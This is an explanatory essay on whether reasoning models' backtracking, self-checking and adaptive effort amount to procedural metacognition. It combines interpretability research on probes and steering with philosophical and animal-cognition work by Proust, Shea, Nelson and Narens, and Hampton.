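# Backtracking, self-verification and adaptive effort in reasoning models as procedural metacognition

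## What reasoning models do when they write "wait"

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. People use these models for mathematics, programming and other work where a first attempt is often wrong. The chain of thought a model writes for one problem is called a trace. According to OpenAI, traces run from a few hundred tokens (roughly, words) to tens of thousands.

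Many reasoning traces resemble a person thinking aloud. The model writes "wait", returns to an earlier step, repeats a calculation, and writes pages on some problems and a few lines on others. In a person, psychologists would call this metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, but whether the term fits the models is an open question. The model may write "wait" in response to a signal of its own uncertainty or of how smoothly the work is going. Or it may write the word without any such signal, because traces containing it earned reward in training or because the model copied the habit from its training text.

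### Tokens, activations and rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. It produces "wait" in the same way, with no separate component interrupting the writing, and the probability of "wait" varies along the reasoning trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured that probability at paragraph breaks in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It averaged 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. The model may be detecting problems in its reasoning, or hard problems may just produce both more errors and more "waits".

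Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the next token. It is calculated as H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is a token's probability and the sum runs over all tokens. Entropy is about 0.2 bits when one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, and 1 bit when two tokens have 50% each. Researchers often use entropy to measure uncertainty, but it combines uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. For example, entropy can be high because the probability is split between "so" and "therefore", even when the model has no uncertainty about the result of a sum.

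A model computes the probabilities for the next token by passing the text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Activations carry far more information than the next token does, which is why much of the research on "wait" examines them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and an update to the parameters makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more probable. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in almost exactly this way, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 outputs per question. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and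 a further reward of equal weight went to outputs that kept to the required format. Each output's "advantage" was its reward minus the average of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and every format is correct, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The same advantage applies to every token in an output, so in a successful output, a "wait" that led nowhere gets the same advantage as one that rescued the solution.

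### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many problems, records the activations at a chosen point, such as the last token of each stated answer, and labels each record right or wrong. The probe is often just a weighted sum of the activations, with weights trained to make the sum high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The researcher then tests it on problems not used in training. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes predicted whether an answer was right before the model had finished its trace.

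If a probe can accurately predict whether a model's answer is correct, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be detecting only how hard the problem is, which predicts correctness quite well and doesn't require the model to track its own performance.

Steering goes after the question of use. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs and watches what happens to its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues supply a clean example. After sentences in which a trace stated an answer, they appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and computed the expected number from the probabilities of the digits. This is the model's verbalised confidence, the confidence it states when asked how sure it is. They then took 100 places with high verbalised confidence and 100 with low, averaged the activations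 in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = mean activation at high confidence − mean activation at low confidence

The result *v* is a direction in activation space. Adding *v* should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. In Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, the best such direction raised the stated number by about 1.0 when added and lowered it by about 3.3 when subtracted.

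So far this only confirms that the tool works on the behaviour it came from. The more informative experiments test whether a direction built from one behaviour changes another, for instance whether a confidence direction changes how often the model backtracks. If it does, something along that direction causally influences backtracking. What that is remains open to interpretation, because a direction can encode more than its label describes. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the wording of a trace usually grows more confident towards the end, so a "confidence" direction might partly encode being nearly finished.

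### A short trace with an error in it

Suppose a train ticket costs 48 euros, a group of 17 gets a quarter off the total, and the question is what the group pays. An invented trace might run like this:

> The group is buying 17 tickets at 48 euros each, with a quarter off. 17 × 50 is 850, and subtracting 17 × 2, which is 34, gives 826. A quarter of 826 is 206.50, so the group pays 619.50 euros. Wait, 850 minus 34 is 816, not 826. A quarter of 816 is 204, so the group pays 612 euros. Let me check that another way. With the discount, one ticket costs 36 euros, and 17 × 36 is 612. That matches, so the answer is 612 euros.

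The trace contains three answer proposals, which are sentences that state a candidate answer where the model could stop. The model first proposes 619.50 euros, then replaces it with 612, and finally proposes 612 again.

**Backtracking** means abandoning or reopening a line of reasoning, or an answer already reached. The invented model backtracks when it drops 619.50. The visible sign is the word "wait", but "850 minus 34 is 816, not 826" would correct the error just as well without it. A model can also write "wait" without reopening anything, as in "Wait, these are train tickets, so the group pays 619.50 euros".

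In real traces, too, "wait" serves different purposes. Hwang and colleagues located the point in a trace where the probability of the right answer jumps most sharply. They found that a "wait" before the jump tends to extend or revise the reasoning, while one after it tends to re-check something already settled. Some of the early ones only continue the current thought, as in "Wait, that's interesting. So ...". *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a trace from a small Qwen model that contains 17 "waits". At a late one, the model questions a step it had already confirmed, then explores fruitlessly for about 700 tokens.

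Models can also backtrack without writing "wait". Latent reasoning models carry out their intermediate steps in activations instead of written text, so *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which answer leads at each internal step. It counts a backtracking event when one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, a different one later does the same, and the later one becomes the final answer. The model backtracked at least once in 32% of instances.

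How researchers count backtracking therefore matters. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts a whole trace as backtracking if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "Wait", "Actually", "Hmm", "Hold on" and "I made a mistake". It found backtracking in 1,584 of 4,550 traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The rule is easy to apply and repeat, but it would count a trace whose only match is "Actually, this is easy" and miss a correction made without any of the phrases.

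Cheng and colleagues examined the answers that three open models proposed while working on five sets of problems. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, yet about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. A backtracking word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" followed at least half of the earlier proposals and only about 2% of the final ones. So the models very often write these words without changing their answer. A check that confirms a right answer may still be worth doing.

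**Self-verification** is a model's checking of its own result without outside feedback. It is usually signaled by a phrase like "let me check", but the phrase marks a real check only if the outcome depends on whether the result is right. The check in the invented trace meets this condition because it works from the price of one ticket, which avoids the subtraction where the slip occurred. Had the model written "Let me check: 850 minus 34 is 826, a quarter of that is 206.50, so 619.50 is correct", it would have used the phrase but repeated the error. The model made the correction to 816 without first announcing a check, after something led it back to 850 minus 34.

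**Adaptive effort** is spending more or less reasoning according to what the problem needs. It shows up in the length of reasoning traces, but a single trace isn't enough to detect it. One re-check is plenty for a problem about 17 train tickets and might be far too little for a competition problem, so the evidence must come from comparing traces across problems of known difficulty. Length can also vary for other reasons, since a model may wander or its user may have asked for more. OpenAI lets developers set reasoning effort on a scale that can run from "none" to "max", and says its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within a setting. Google likewise says its Gemini models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default. Neither description explains how the models make this adjustment internally.

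### The "aha moment"

The example that made these behaviours famous comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An intermediate version of the model was working out the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, for *a* greater than 1. It squared the equation twice, got a fourth-degree polynomial, and later wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step, and returned to the original equation.

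DeepSeek also used "aha moment" for a sudden rise, during training, in how often the model wrote "wait" when reflecting. Over the same training, the average length of its responses grew and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In a caption, DeepSeek described the model as learning "to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the R1 models reason, also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of reconsideration.

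The famous DeepSeek trace is weaker evidence of rethinking than its reputation suggests. It shows that the model wrote "wait" and started over, but not whether there was an error to find or whether starting over helped. The algebra that DeepSeek printed from before the "wait" is correct. The part it printed from afterwards begins by squaring the same equation again and breaks off before any answer.

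### Which models outsiders can inspect

Researchers need the raw trace to count "waits" and the activations to probe or steer a model, but outsiders get neither for the strongest commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, what users see is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes a summary, and the newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI offers an optional summary and a token count for GPT-6.2 Astra but keeps the reasoning tokens hidden, and Google returns summaries and encrypted signatures for Gemini 3. Summaries are a poor substitute for the raw trace because counting the "waits" in them would measure the summariser's writing.

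Some Chinese developers are more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a field that returns the chain of thought of its V4 models, and Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* describes the same for Kimi. Moonshot AI has also released all 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, of Kimi K3, its previous flagship. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model and record or alter its activations.

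Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The models used to study "wait" are further behind, because probing and steering experiments mostly use small models that are cheap to run. Cheng and colleagues steered three models with 32 billion parameters each, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3, and one of the three is a distilled model that DeepSeek released alongside R1. Results from models like these may or may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and for now only the companies that built those two can check.

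## Procedural metacognition without thoughts about thoughts

Recordings of a model's activations can't tell us much about metacognition unless we have some idea of what it would look like in them. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart showed that people can predict fairly reliably whether they will later remember something they can't recall now, and in the following decade John Flavell coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" for such abilities. The philosopher Joëlle Proust, in *Metacognition* (2025), describes two definitions that have competed ever since. Some researchers define metacognition as knowledge of one's own thinking, so only a creature able to think about its thoughts can have it. Others define it as the ability to regulate one's own thinking, which a creature might have without any idea that it thinks. A language model could meet the second definition much more easily, so it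 matters whether that definition is too lenient.

### An object level and a meta-level

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, supplied the framework that Proust and many others still use. They split cognition into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which lets the meta-level start, continue or stop an activity.

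When a student learns vocabulary, the object level memorises the words. The meta-level judges how well the student knows each word, compares that with how well they want to know it, and ends the study of that word once the two match. This judgement can be poor. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall everything, but they then recalled only 49%. They were still monitoring, because they used their judgement to decide when to stop.

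Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens mention a spy-like mechanism that receives information about a system but cannot influence it. A language model would resemble the spy if a probe could read correctness from its activations but that information did not affect what the model wrote. Conversely, a model that wrote "wait" every 200 tokens would be interrupting its own reasoning without monitoring it.

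The framework doesn't require the two levels to be separate modules. A level is "meta" because it has a model of the object level, while the object level has no model of it. Two department heads who discuss their departments influence each other, but neither is on a meta-level. Nelson and Narens don't say how detailed the model has to be. For the student, a running estimate of how well they know each word seems to be enough.

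### Feelings that do the monitoring

Contestants in television quizzes often press the buzzer before they have the answer. Nelson and Narens compare this to the feeling of knowing, a person's judgement that they know something they cannot currently recall. People make this judgement fairly accurately, and faster than they can recall the answer. The feeling affects whether they keep searching their memory.

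Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that the contestant's feeling requires neither a concept of knowledge nor a concept of oneself. On this view, the feeling differs from the thought "I know this", which requires both concepts because it is a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation as such.

Proust's argument starts from what the feeling of knowing responds to. In experiments by Asher Koriat and his group, people's judgements of what they would remember depended mostly on how soon something came to mind, how long the search took and how many alternatives the question brought up. These are properties of the "vehicle", the brain activity that carries a thought, as opposed to the thought's content. Unconscious heuristics turn such cues into a feeling of more or less confidence. The person acts on the feeling by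 searching on, giving up or asking for help, and the outcome adjusts how the brain treats the same cues next time. The person never has to inspect a memory and classify it as knowledge. The account also explains why, as Proust points out in *How does metacognition work?*, wrong fragments of a name can produce a strong feeling of knowing just as right ones can.

Proust calls this procedural metacognition and contrasts it with a conceptual kind. A student who skips a geometry question because "I'm bad at geometry" relies on a belief about themselves. They can state the belief, and they could make the same judgement about a classmate. A student who tries the question, gets nowhere and moves on relies on cues that exist only during the attempt, and may be unable to explain the decision. A reasoning model can easily imitate the first student. It can write "competition problems are tricky, so I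 should be careful" before attempting anything, because its training text contains many such remarks.

Some of the best evidence that the two kinds are separate comes from small children. In a study that Proust describes, children aged three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, picked each animal's partner from four options, and rated their confidence on a scale of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, yet they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly. Gaze alone shows that children monitor their memory, but not that they use this to control what they do. In another study, three-year-olds chose sensibly which trials to skip, and how well they did this did not correlate with their scores on false-belief tests. A missing correlation is weak evidence by itself, since noisy tests can hide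 one. But together the two results make it hard to argue that children must understand what a belief is before they can act on their own uncertainty. Researchers have reported similar skipping in monkeys and other animals.

The smiley experiment also suggests that a model's verbalised confidence cannot settle whether the model monitors itself. That confidence could be worthless even if the model's internal monitoring is quite good, or the reverse.

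### When a conclusion seems to follow

A feeling of knowing concerns memory. Because reasoning models mostly reason, the nearest well-studied human counterpart is the feeling of rightness, the sense that an answer one has just reached is correct. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The stronger the feeling that the first answer is right, the less people reconsider it. The feeling is an imperfect guide because it depends largely on how easily the answer came.

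In the invented trace about train tickets, a feeling of rightness would attach to a proposed answer, such as 619.50 euros. But the error was in a single step, "850 minus 34 is 826", and a model that checks steps would need something that attaches to individual steps. Nicholas Shea argues in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* (2024) that people have this.

Shea begins with the philosopher Paul Boghossian's case of an anxious man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it means, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow. Similarly, a reader may understand every line of a mathematical proof but not see why one line leads to the next. Both lack a sense that the conclusion follows, and the question is what that sense is.

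One answer is that the thinker believes the conclusion follows from the premises. But that belief would be another premise, so the thinker would need a further belief that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on without end. Another answer is that good reasoning is just a flexible pattern of thoughts causing other thoughts. This avoids the regress but doesn't distinguish the anxious man's leap from an ordinary inference. Shea proposes a middle position, in which making an inference automatically produces a feeling of reliability, high or low, and the thinker needs no concept of inference or reliability to have that feeling.

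Two card puzzles illustrate the feeling. In the first, any card that is green at the top is red at the bottom. This card is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom. In the second, any card that is blue at the top is yellow at the bottom. This card is not yellow at the bottom, so it is not blue at the top. Both inferences are valid, but most people make the first smoothly and pause briefly over the second. In Shea's view, when an inference feels less reliable, people are more likely to stop, deliberate or distrust the result. With experience, an inference pattern comes to feel less reliable if it has led to contradictions, failed expectations or puzzled looks from other people.

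This is the closest human counterpart to a model that checks a step without first deciding to, though the match is not exact. The feeling Shea describes mainly reflects how well a type of inference has worked in the past. In the train ticket example, it might mark subtraction with borrowing as error-prone, which is different from registering that this particular subtraction has gone wrong. Shea suggests that the feeling of low reliability may be related to the feeling of error people report when a calculation goes wrong, but leaves the connection open. The whole proposal is also an extrapolation, because the reasoning experiments Shea draws on measured people's confidence in conclusions. Valid inferences tended to make a conclusion feel more right, for instance, which is consistent with a separate feeling about the step but doesn't isolate one.

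### Is any of this about the mind?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals and infants have feelings such as uncertainty and curiosity but denies that these monitor anything. As Proust presents the view, they are first-order states, which means they are directed at the world. A curious animal has an attitude whose content is a question, such as what that thing is, and the attitude pushes it to go and look. An animal facing a difficult choice may feel bad about the reward it is likely to miss rather than the quality of its own perception.

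Proust agrees that the feelings don't represent mental states as such, but replies that they still track how well the processing is going. In the experiments she cites, behaviour followed accuracy in ways that expected reward alone could not explain. She also asks what triggers curiosity. If it is a gap in the animal's information, something must have registered the gap and perhaps measured it. Carruthers could answer that a failed search may be enough to register a gap. That seems fair for a simple yes-or-no gap, but less convincing for a graded signal that tracks the animal's accuracy from one trial to the next.

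In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Peter Langland-Hassan raises a subtler objection to Proust, which comes from the psychologist Josef Perner. An animal that skips a trial may have judged only that the trial is difficult. Whether a task is difficult depends on who attempts it, but whether a room feels hot also depends on who is in it, and nobody calls "this room is hot" a metacognitive report. Langland-Hassan finds no answer to this in Proust's book on metacognition and offers a partial answer of his own. A creature that judges difficulty through its own attempt at the question, rather than by an objective standard, has the raw material for knowing that it doesn't know. For a language model, this suggests looking for a signal that depends on how the particular attempt is going.

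The objection that has caused Proust the most trouble is that self-regulation is everywhere. A thermostat detects a discrepancy and corrects it. Langland-Hassan warns that the brain predicts and corrects its own operations so constantly that swatting a fly or jumping rope could count as metacognition. Proust replies that a process is metacognitive because of its function, not because it has a feedback loop. The loop has to regulate an activity that aims at information, such as remembering or solving a problem. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light doesn't qualify because, in Proust's view, its function is to protect the eye. A thermostat doesn't qualify either, since it regulates the temperature of a room.

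That reply works less well for an example in Jennifer Nagel's *The Meanings of Metacognition* (2014). As darkness falls, people rely less on sight and more on touch and hearing, and the brain balances these senses almost perfectly. This process aims at information, but Nagel says nobody would count it as metacognitive, because nothing in the brain has to evaluate vision. When an image is blurred, a wider spread of neurons fires, and the spread by itself reduces the influence of vision on the result. To exclude such cases, Proust adds that metacognition works through conscious feelings, which a person can act on or ignore.

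Shea, Boldt and colleagues, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, consider much the same neural spread as Nagel but reach a different conclusion. They distinguish metacognitive information, which is any correlation with a property of a cognitive process, from a metacognitive representation, which is such information used to control cognition. If the brain uses the spread to set how much influence vision has, they count that as metacognition, whether or not it is conscious. The disagreement with Nagel depends on whether anything uses the spread or the spread simply has its effect.

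Language models raise the same issue more sharply. A model may write "wait" more often when its predictions are uncertain just because its next-token probabilities are more spread out, which leaves more probability for less likely words. This could happen without any part of the model detecting the uncertainty.

Nagel also doubts that feelings can guide thinking without thoughts about the mind. She points out that people stop drawing conclusions about themselves from how hard it was to recall something once an experimenter blames the difficulty on background music. This shows that beliefs about a feeling's source can change its effect, but not that the feeling has no effect without such beliefs. The three-year-olds who skip trials suggest that a feeling can have an effect without them.

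Shea's earlier work threatens the "without" from the opposite direction. Shea, in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), argues that even the signals by which animals learn from rewards are metarepresentations. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain produce a reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is

δ = *r* − *V*

where *r* is the reward received and *V* is the reward expected. If a monkey expects 5 drops of juice and gets 8, δ is +3, and the expectation rises for next time. The signal is correct only if the stored expectation was too low by that amount, so its correctness depends on the content of another representation. By Shea's definition that is enough for metarepresentation, and it requires no concepts. The 2024 paper extends the argument to the feeling of reliability, which Shea interprets as representing something like "this transition is reliable".

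If Shea is right, procedural metacognition does involve representations of representations, and Proust's claim that it doesn't is too strong. This is a limited problem for Proust, who reserves "metarepresentation" for representations that use concepts to refer to the content of a thought, which dopamine neurons don't do. Both hold that a creature can monitor and control its cognition without any *concept* of a mental state, and that is the claim that matters for models. However, Shea's position worsens the worry about ubiquity, because it implies that very simple learning systems have representations of representations.

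### A working definition

Research on language models uses the word even more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026) and found no clear definition or consensus. Many papers apply "metacognition" to any case in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Others use it for the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations, or to maintain performance by changing strategy when the task changes. In one "meta-reasoning" framework, researchers instruct a model to judge whether a solution is correct and find the faulty step, which it could do just as well with somebody else's solution. On the loosest of these uses, every trace that contains a correction displays metacognition, so there is no need to investigate whether "wait" is a sign of it.

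A useful definition has to leave that question open. Putting together what survives of the arguments above, a system has procedural metacognition if:

1. it has an internal signal,
2. the signal covaries with the quality of the system's own processing,
3. the signal causes changes in that processing, and
4. it causes them because it carries that information.

A thermostat does not meet the definition, because its signal covaries with the temperature of a room. The reward prediction error arguably does, since it tracks errors in the animal's own predictions and corrects them for that reason. Anyone who wants to reserve "metacognition" for something more sophisticated will find this definition too liberal. That does little harm for reasoning models, where the interesting question is whether backtracking, self-verification and adaptive effort depend on a self-correcting loop, rather than whether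 one exists somewhere in the network. "Processing" here therefore means the reasoning that produces the trace.

**An internal signal.** Many activations are candidates for this signal. To rule out cases like Nagel's, other parts of the computation must be able to respond to the signal, beyond whatever the processing does by itself. A neural network can meet this condition because later layers can respond to a signal that forms in earlier ones, and at each new token the model can also use activations from previous tokens. Doubtful wording in the trace is a weaker candidate because any reader can see it. A model that backtracks because its text looks shaky might do the same with another model's text.

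Correctness probes suggest that networks can meet the condition of having a signal that covaries with the quality of their own processing, but Perner's objection applies to them. A signal that tracks quality, and not just the difficulty of the problem, should differ between a good and a bad attempt at the same problem. The most persuasive evidence would be a self-specific cue, whose value depends on the model's own competence and would therefore differ for another model reading the same text.

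The signal has to alter the reasoning itself, for example by making the model reopen a step, and not just the confidence the model states when asked. Steering can test this. In standard language models, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones, so a signal that forms in a high layer can reach the low layers only through the token the model writes, which the low layers then process as input. Writing "wait" could therefore itself be part of the downward flow that Nelson and Narens call control.

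The hardest condition to establish is that the signal affects behaviour **because it carries that information**. Suppose a direction in activation space mostly encodes how close a trace is to its end, a possibility that Cheng and colleagues raised about their confidence direction. Answers near the end might be right more often, and pushing the model along the direction might reduce backtracking. The signal would then covary with quality and change behaviour, but only because the model had learned to wrap up towards the end. Training could create the required link if "waits" that followed a low signal corrected more answers than other "waits" did. People's use of ease as a sign of truth seems to pass a test of this sort. In an experiment Nagel describes, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood after brief feedback that easily read statements were false.

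None of the four conditions requires felt experience, though Proust would add it. She argues that feelings must be conscious to be flexible, because they give the mind a common currency for weighing confidence against risk and reward. But the human evidence doesn't clearly support making consciousness a requirement. Shea, Boldt and colleagues cite experiments in which people slowed down after errors they did not know they had made, and a patient who adapted to the difficulty of a task without experiencing mental effort. Shea also notes that researchers have not firmly established whether procedural metacognition always works through feelings, particularly in animals. In a network, activations are already numbers that later layers can weigh against one another, so it is unclear what a feeling would add. A reader who sides with Proust can treat the four conditions as necessary but not sufficient.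 Experiments on backtracking could then show that a model has the right kind of control, but not that it has metacognition in Proust's full sense.

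## Two explanations and how far they exclude each other

Whether a reasoning model meets the working definition depends on what triggers its backtracking. According to the signal explanation, something in the model's activations tracks how likely its own reasoning is to be wrong, and the model backtracks more when that estimate rises. According to the pattern explanation, the model backtracks because the problem or the text so far has features that were associated in training with reward or with the word "wait". Such features could include a newly stated answer, the word "probably", or a problem that looks like a competition question.

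Both explanations predict many "waits" on hard problems, because hard problems tend to have the features and also produce errors. Their predictions differ when two problems look equally hard but the model nearly always solves one and usually fails the other. The signal explanation predicts more backtracking on the problem the model usually fails, while the pattern explanation predicts about the same amount on both.

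### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists have argued over a similar pair of explanations since 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues published an experiment with a dolphin. The dolphin had to press one paddle if a tone was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed the third paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made most of its mistakes.

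The psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), lists three cues or mechanisms that could produce this behaviour in an animal that only seems able to tell when it is unsure.

The simplest cue is a feature of the stimulus. The dolphin had earned fewer rewards on tones near 2,100 Hz, so it may have learned to avoid them. An experimenter can test this by moving the task to new frequencies, where an animal that had only learned about certain tones would have to start again. A language model could likewise learn to produce many "waits" on geometry problems.

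Animals also produce cues themselves by hesitating and looking back and forth when they don't know how to respond. They could learn to decline a trial whenever they notice themselves doing this. Hampton points out that the hesitation need not come from awareness of uncertainty, since it may just happen when no response is strong. The experimenter can exclude this cue by making the animal decide whether to take the test before seeing it. Hedging words in a trace are the counterpart in a language model.

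Hampton's remaining alternative explanation is response competition. If an animal can answer or decline at the same moment, and it isn't strongly drawn to any answer, it will decline more often by default. Similarly, a model could produce "wait" merely because its next-token probabilities are spread out. Experimenters can remove this competition for an animal by offering the choice to decline before or after the test. It is harder to remove for a model, because every possible next token always competes with every other.

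In Hampton's 2001 experiment, rhesus monkeys saw an image and then, after a delay but before the memory test appeared, chose whether to take the test. They could win a favoured food by taking it or get a less attractive one by declining. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, and when Hampton showed no image at all, they overwhelmingly declined. Of the seven sets of experiments Hampton compares, only this one makes all three alternatives to introspection impossible or unlikely, but Hampton still calls the case for introspection tentative. Ten years after that comparison, Hampton (2019) considered the grounds for metacognition in at least some primates solid.

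Smith's group tried to remove the influence of reward more directly. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave monkeys and people a series of quite different tasks, with only summary feedback after each block of trials. This made it hard for either species to connect a reward with a particular response, yet both still declined the hardest trials. Couchman and colleagues took this as evidence that the monkeys might be monitoring their decisions.

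Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied with a computer model that learns by simple reinforcement and has no component for monitoring decisions. The model accounts for the key findings of the transfer experiment, so delaying the feedback had not excluded learning from reward. But the fact that a model can reproduce the monkeys' behaviour doesn't establish that monkeys work the same way as the model.

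Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, showed that a model's close fit to behaviour can prove little. They fitted two models, each with two adjustable numbers, to about 3,000 trials in which a macaque could judge a box of dots sparse or dense, or skip the trial. In the "associative" model, past errors weaken the animal's tendency to give either answer near the middle of the scale, and it skips when that tendency falls below a fixed threshold. In the "metacognitive" model, the animal skips when its impression of the density falls between two confidence limits. The associative model's predictions differed from the macaque's response proportions by 0.019 on average, and the metacognitive model's by 0.014.

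Each model could also reproduce the other's results. When Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's output, the average difference was 0.0013. They concluded that the models were the same mathematics under different labels. Their demonstration covers one task with immediate feedback, and they built the associative model themselves, so the result doesn't refute Le Pelley's account of the transfer experiment. But it does suggest that researchers can't choose between the signal and pattern explanations just by showing that reasoning models write "wait" more often as problems get harder, however well either explanation fits the curve.

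A better experiment tests a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes one that varied how hard it was for monkeys to look for a reward before choosing. If looking were just a learned habit, making it harder should have the same effect whether or not the monkey already knew where the reward was. Of nine monkeys that otherwise behaved as if they monitored their knowledge, five tended to look less when looking was harder and they already knew the location, but kept looking when they didn't know it. The difference was statistically significant in only three.

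Carruthers's view that animals' feelings are directed at the world offers a third explanation. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that the monkeys do more than follow learned associations, but think they skip a difficult trial because they foresee that either answer will probably lead to a boring pause. The behavior of capuchin monkeys fits this account quite well. They made little sensible use of the skip option when choosing between two items, where a guess was right half the time, but began to use it sensibly with six items, where guessing succeeded less than 20% of the time.

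The working definition can leave this dispute open, because an estimate of risk could carry information about the monkey's own processing even if, as Carruthers and Williams hold, it isn't *about* a mental state.

### "Training rewarded it, so it is only a pattern"

Many people find the pattern explanation obvious once they know how reasoning models learn. The argument is that training rewarded backtracking and reward can only teach a model to respond to surface features, so backtracking is a response to surface features.

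The premise that reward was involved is plausible for many models. The other premise is wrong, because what a model learns to respond to depends on what helps it earn reward, and a signal of its own errors could help a great deal.

Suppose a model's first answer is right 70% of the time. A re-check repairs half of the wrong answers but spoils one in ten of the right ones. The change in accuracy is then

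gain = 0.3 × *h* × 0.5 − 0.7 × *f* × 0.1

where *h* is the share of wrong answers that the model re-checks and *f* is the share of right answers that it re-checks. A model that re-checks everything has *h* = *f* = 1 and gets 78% right. If an internal signal makes it re-check 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, it gets 80.6% right, with re-checks on only 38% of problems. Spreading the same number of re-checks at random would give 73%. Training that rewards right answers would therefore favour the model with the signal, provided that its activations contain such a signal and training happens to find it.

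But reward doesn't always favor selective checking. If re-checks never spoiled a right answer, the model that re-checked everything would reach 85% and the one with the signal only 82%. An outcome reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so a model with harmless checks and enough room to write loses no reward by checking constantly. The pressure to be selective comes from checks that spoil right answers, limits on length or a penalty for long traces.

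The formula also doesn't depend on where *h* and *f* come from. If being a geometry problem predicted the model's errors as well as an internal signal did, a model that re-checked every geometry problem would earn the same reward. Training rewards the use of accurate cues, whether they are internal or in the text, and an internal signal is worth learning only for errors that simpler cues miss. Training with reward is therefore compatible with either explanation.

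The same point applies to animals. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments in rodents and monkeys in which inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex changed how well the animals' confidence tracked their accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. This suggests that a separate computation evaluates the animals' decisions. The animals might nonetheless have learned that computation by model-free reinforcement learning (learning from experience which actions lead to reward, without building a model of why). A brain can thus acquire a monitoring process through reward, and the process can run automatically.

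Carruthers has since moved some way towards this view. According to Nagel's *Natural curiosity* (2023), he now thinks that a kind of "model-free metacognition" guides animal curiosity. Here "model-free" means without a model of one's own mind, and does not describe how the animal learned. Nagel's own account of curiosity relies on surprise, the signal that arises when events violate an expectation. An animal can be surprised without understanding what knowledge is, and in Nagel's account surprise itself acts as a reward. If that is right, explaining a behaviour as a product of reward does not compete with explaining it as a response to one's own cognitive state.

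### "It writes that it doubts, so it doubts"

The opposite argument is that the model must be unsure when it writes "Wait, I'm not sure about this" in its trace, because only an unsure system would write that.

A model can express doubt by copying how people write, in which case its words reflect other people's doubt rather than its own. Language models learn from text by people, including students who got stuck and forum users who weren't certain. To predict such text well, a model must predict where the writer would express doubt. For example, a model could be nearly certain of the correct answer to a famous and much-debated probability puzzle and still write "hmm, this is confusing", because people usually write that when they discuss the puzzle.

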